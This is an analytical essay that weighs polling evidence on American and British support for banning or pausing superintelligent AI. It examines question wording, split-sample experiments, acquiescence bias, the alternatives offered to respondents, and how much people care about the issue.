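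A fall that steep is unlikely for a superintelligence ban because nobody relies on superintelligence yet, whereas a ban on slaughterhouses would take away meat that most Americans eat and buy every week. People may also feel that they ought to disapprove of factory farming, and there is less social pressure to disapprove of AI. FLI's respondents had already considered reasons on both sides, which makes the FLI poll more like Rethink Priorities' surveys than like the Sentience Institute's. But unlike Rethink Priorities, FLI did not include an argument against the ban itself.

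The point about self-interest has a weakness, because people know what they would lose without meat, while the benefits of superintelligence are as hypothetical as its dangers. A ban can therefore seem to involve no sacrifice, even to someone whose illness superintelligence might have cured. Support could fall once opponents campaign on what people would lose.

### Who chose the questions and the headlines?

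ITIF's main complaint about Blue Rose Research was that it had presented a campaign document as a poll. Respondents had to choose between helping American workers, even if that limited technology companies' profits, and helping the companies, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. They read about an economy "already rigged for the elite" and saw a script for a political advert claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure for which ITIF found no credible basis. ITIF thought the report's last slide revealed its campaign purpose by identifying which messages increase support for Democrats.

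Little of this applies to the FLI poll. Its main question offered more than two positions, and its description of superhuman AI was fairly even-handed, apart from the line about months or weeks.

ITIF also accused Blue Rose of leading with the alarming number and burying the balanced one, and FLI is more vulnerable to this criticism. FLI's three highlights all show a cautious public. They leave out the 67% who called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, a slightly higher figure than for any of the risks. According to the headline of Hardin's press release, the poll shows Americans "Don't Want It", although only 30% had said never.

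Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, makes a different complaint in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. He cites a large study by a British group, which found that warnings of human extinction had largely failed. Messages about AI in warfare and environmental damage were better received, and job losses and harm to children motivated people to act. Ng credits the AI Panic newsletter for the tip. The study is probably *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*, which appears in Reletter's listing for the newsletter, *AI PANIC*.

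Campaigners sometimes publish this kind of work openly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and published their advice in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that talk of extinction hasn't led to sustained action, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

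FLI and ControlAI asked about superintelligence because they want to stop it. It would therefore have been a poor choice of subject if they had simply wanted to stir people up. Ng makes an exception for such campaigners, saying that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction even though he deeply disagrees with them.

Ng and ITIF have positions of their own. In the same letter, Ng backs a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development. ITIF argues that living costs will fall only through higher productivity, which "necessarily means that technology eliminates some jobs". Surveys of AI researchers have also drawn suspicion over their sponsors. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some backers of AI Impacts, a group that runs such surveys, had also supported campaigns about existential risk. Critics suggested that this might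 have influenced how the group framed its questions.

The best reply to these suspicions is to let people read the questions. ITIF could criticise the Blue Rose survey in detail because it could quote the wording. Bryson Gillette published the descriptions that FLI's respondents read, along with results that don't help FLI's case. ControlAI has a weaker defence, since its results page gives only paraphrases of the questions.

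## Does the answer change when the question changes?

Pollsters can test the effect of wording with a split-sample experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question and compare the answers. Apart from chance, the groups differ only in the version they read, so a large gap must come from the wording. Comparing two separate polls is a much weaker test, because the samples, dates and preceding questions usually differ too.

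Chance affects the results from both groups, so the margin of error on the difference between them is wider than on either result alone. For two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ in support, the margin on the difference is 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂). With 1,000 people in each group and support near 60%, the margin is about 4.3 points.

Nobody appears to have published a split-sample experiment on banning superintelligence. The nearest one is from 2023 and concerns a pause.

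### Experiments on wording

In April 2023, shortly after FLI's open letter asking for a pause, YouGov split American respondents into three groups. It asked one group only whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and 58% supported it. Support was 61% among those who first read the supporters' case and 60% among those who first read both sides. These differences could easily be due to chance, and YouGov concluded that the wording made little difference, at least in the versions it tried.

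Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults about the pause in the same month, using wording meant to be more neutral. YouGov had mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders signing the letter in one version of its question. Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" had signed and that others disagreed. It found that 51% supported the pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Rethink Priorities thought the wording might explain the lower support. But it also used a different pool of respondents, and a fifth of them chose a neutral answer, so the wording may not be the whole reason.

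Either way, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one. This is some evidence against the idea that campaigners get majorities only by asking leading questions. But the evidence is old, and it concerns a six-month pause on some kinds of AI, which is a much smaller request than a possibly permanent ban on superintelligence.

How pollsters describe the technology may matter more than which arguments they include. Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" in a poll in early 2023, and only 9% of respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 48% in the Rethink Priorities poll. Rethink Priorities also offered more answer options, which might account for part of the gap. Both organisations also asked, in almost the same words, whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.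 Monmouth found 55% in favour and Rethink Priorities 70%, so a 15-point gap between any two polls in this section may have nothing to do with wording.

The one split-sample result from 2025 comes from Pulse, a large survey of US adults that Rethink Priorities repeats to track opinion. Between February and April, about 1,400 people rated a statement of concern about problems such as biased algorithms and privacy violations. About as many others rated a version that put those problems ahead of more speculative dangers. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement was lower for the comparison (1.0) than for the plain statement (1.4), but positive for both. The researchers suspect that the public worries about several kinds of AI risk at once and doesn't want to play one down to express concern about another.

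### Would people agree to anything?

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions*, measured it by giving people opposite versions of the same question. Some respondents judged the claim that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and others judged the claim that he did not. If nobody acquiesced, both versions would show the same share of people believing in the endorsement. According to *Survey quality and acquiescence bias*, Hill and Roberts found that acquiescence can inflate estimates of some conspiracy beliefs by more than 50%. Younger people, the least educated and those at both political extremes were the most prone to it.

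Acquiescence bias inflates support for unpopular views far more than for popular ones. Suppose a tenth of respondents say yes to everything. A belief held by 20% of the others would then poll at 28%, which is 40% too high. In ControlAI's British poll, 60% backed a ban on smarter-than-human AI. If a tenth of all respondents had said yes to everything, excluding them would leave 50 supporters out of every 90 people, or 56%, which is still a majority.

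FLI's headline question mostly avoids this problem, because respondents picked one position from several. The problem is more likely to affect ControlAI's ten proposals, FLI's separate ratings of each policy, and a June 2026 result in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). In that result, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", and 8% disagreed.

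Researchers can partly offset acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, by including statements that point the other way. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a survey on attitudes to AI, asked respondents to rate their agreement with three statements about slowing AI down from 1 to 7. Two supported slowing it, and one opposed government regulation that would do so. The researchers reversed the scores on the last, so someone who strongly agreed with all three would average 5 instead of 7. They did not include an opposing statement among the three about bans, one of which concerned AI smarter than humans, and all three began with "I support".

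Some evidence suggests that Americans don't just agree with whatever they read about AI. In Pulse, respondents rated the view that developers should speed AI up to gain its benefits, and their average agreement was −0.3, which is slight disagreement. A more relevant result comes from the Bryson Gillette poll that Mousicos reported, in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. If the poll asked whether respondents supported or opposed this, a tendency to agree would have pushed them towards support, yet a majority still opposed it.

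### A ban compared with what?

In its survey of likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked the same people about nearly the same ban twice, each time with a different alternative. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than existing systems, until further research proved that such AI would be safe. One alternative was "regulatory guardrails", which would require companies to meet safety and security standards and to prevent their most advanced models from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. The other was "no regulation", which would leave all responsibility for illegal activity with users.

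| Choice | Ban | Alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or regulatory guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

At least 42% of these voters therefore chose the ban over no regulation but didn't choose it over guardrails. The institute concludes that support for the ban looks more like a rejection of unregulated AI than a call for prohibition. It found the same pattern with a local ban on data centres. Support for that ban was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% when the alternative was data centres whose AI had to follow safety rules.

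This is the strongest evidence that the answer depends on the question, but it doesn't come from a split-sample experiment. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, and just before the question about a ban they had chosen guardrails over no regulation by 78% to 8%. Some may have stuck with guardrails for consistency. The wording of the guardrails option also implies that companies can stop advanced AI from evading human control, which many supporters of a ban doubt. The ban covered everything more powerful than today's systems, so a voter could reject it and still want to outlaw superintelligence.

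FLI's respondents had more positions to choose from than these voters did. If one of those positions was to build superhuman AI under strict rules, almost everyone who chose it must be among the 16% whom Bryson Gillette labelled "ambiguous".

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave US adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Slowing down was the most popular, at 47%, while 30% wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, likewise concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

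Quinnipiac's 30% and FLI's 64% are hard to compare because Quinnipiac asked about powerful AI systems and FLI asked about superhuman AI. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that half the support for a ban disappears once people can choose to slow down. Someone may want companies to develop chatbots more slowly and never to build a superintelligence. FLI's policy ratings fit this reading, since nearly three-quarters of its respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI (Future of Life Institute, 2025), compared with the 77% in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted to slow down or stop.

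When pollsters ask only about the current pace, most Americans say it is too fast, even with a middle option. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results from a survey of US adults on 17–23 February 2026:

- 63% said AI was advancing too quickly
- 19% said about the right pace
- 2% said too slowly
- 16% weren't sure.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a later poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on 8 October. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. These add up to 99%, so hardly anyone was unsure. The share saying "too fast" was almost the same whether or not many people chose "not sure", which suggests that it doesn't include many people who had no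 view. These results don't show support for a ban, since a person can think AI is moving too fast and only want it to slow down.

### Other polls on stopping AI

Verasight, a survey company, ran and paid for a poll of 1,509 US adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025, shortly before FLI's. According to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, respondents read that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on AI "that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place". Of the respondents, 36% were strongly in favour of the pause, 31% somewhat in favour, 17% unsure, 11% somewhat opposed and 5% strongly opposed.

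That makes 67% for and 16% against, or about four to one. The question mentions experts who want a pause and none who don't, but a similar imbalance had hardly any effect in YouGov's experiment. The condition for ending the pause matters more. Verasight's pause would last until there are regulations, which a legislature could pass next year, while FLI's would last until someone confirms that superhuman AI is safe and controllable, which may never happen.

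Bryson Gillette's September 2026 poll is the closest match to FLI's in subject and country. Mousicos presents it as the firm's own survey. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, "including scientific research, strategy, and persuasion". That definition is much shorter than FLI's description, and Mousicos mentions no warning that such AI could arrive within months or weeks. In the new poll, 61% of respondents thought humans would keep little or no control over a superintelligence, and opposition was 58%. If FLI's long description had produced most of its 64%, opposition should have been much lower after the shorter one. But the comparison is rough, because the new poll came a year later and covered registered voters instead of all adults.

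In September 2026 the progressive news site Common Dreams reported that 68% of US voters supported the bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar (*68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 2026). The headline describes the bill as both a pause on AI and a ban on superintelligence, so respondents could have supported it because they wanted either one. The 68% deserves little weight unless readers know who paid for the poll and how the pollster described the bill.

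Other polls have mentioned possible downsides of caution, such as slower progress or losing ground to China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), a Fox News article, reported that 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage AI's risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. Before asking about shared international safety standards, the AI Policy Institute told respondents that opponents feared the standards would slow American progress while China carried on without restrictions. Support was 55%, with 26% opposed and 19% unsure. This majority was far smaller than the 82% who had agreed, without being given an opposing argument, that companies should be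 able to control smarter-than-human AI before building it.

### How much do people care?

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A large majority may favour a policy that almost none of them would base their vote on, write to a politician about or even remember a week later.

Everyday worry about AI was fairly low in early 2025. According to Rethink Priorities, 19% of the roughly 5,600 US adults in its Pulse survey did not worry at all about AI's effects on their lives and society, 37% worried only a little, and 29% worried a fair amount. Concern had grown since April 2023, when 72% of adults worried little or not at all, but most of that growth came before the second half of 2024.

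Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the UK, in June 2025. People ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Little other British evidence dates from after the ControlAI poll, and this survey concerns AI in general, so it doesn't show whether British support for a ban has changed.

The same researchers tested messages on Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, and the results help to explain why extinction doesn't motivate more people. They wrote 18 messages on six themes. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, 15 times, and picked the most and least compelling each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. This method only ranks messages against each other, so the extinction messages may still have persuaded some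 people. But the results suggest that campaigners against superintelligence are leading with the theme people find least compelling.

Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, however, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. In April 2023, YouGov found that only 18% of Americans were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. The rise from 46% to 73% is too large to dismiss, even though a threat to survival is milder than the end of humanity.

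But people who say they are concerned about extinction when a pollster brings it up may not worry about it in daily life. Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" in YouGov's question could mean that people think extinction is likely, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it. In the same month that YouGov found 46% were concerned, 72% of Rethink Priorities' respondents worried about AI little or not at all, and only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Quinnipiac's 73% could likewise include many people who worry little about AI. Its respondents were also more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%), and a ban aimed at loss of control would address only part of those concerns.

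Americans became more negative about AI overall between 2025 and early 2026. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). Bentley University and Gallup found that the negative share on a similar question rose from 31% to nearly 40% (Semafor, *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*). Quinnipiac's figure was 53% by September, so the shift seems to have levelled off.

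The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a better measure of change during 2026, because the same 1,241 US adults answered in both February–March and June–July. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country barely changed, from 42% to 40%, but opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%.

AI may now influence some votes. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. But that preference requires no trade-off until it conflicts with a voter's views on prices or immigration. Ortutay and Sanders found that few Americans thought either main party was better at handling AI, which gives voters who care about AI little reason to switch parties.

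### Which objections hold up?

The claim that leading wording produced these majorities looks weak. Opposition to superintelligence, or support for pausing AI, reached at least 51% whether the questions were short or long, and whether they gave arguments from both sides or none. Acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to agree with what they are asked, probably inflates some of the figures, especially the highest, but is unlikely to account for the majorities.

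The claim that people invent their opinions on the spot is harder to judge. Invented answers should change when someone asks again. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, the correlation between people's answers four months apart was 0.64 on AI's expected effect on the country, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The correlation was 0.66 on how often they had used AI in the past month, a factual question about their own behavior. Many Americans evidently have a settled view of AI in general. Nobody has run the same check on superintelligence, which they know much less about.

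The critics' strongest argument is that support for a ban depends on the alternative. This applies especially to ControlAI's 60%, because respondents judged each proposal separately and never had to choose between a ban and strict regulation. The 30% of FLI's respondents who answered "never" had rejected at least one milder option, so their support for a ban is firmer.

The objection about a ban's downsides remains largely untested. Majorities stay cautious when pollsters mention slower progress or competition with China, but those questions were about standards and careful development rather than a ban. No pollster has asked about a superintelligence ban while telling only a random half of the sample about its likely downsides, such as delayed medical treatments or another country building superintelligence first. Nor has any pollster tested whether answers change depending on who would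 certify that a superintelligence is safe.
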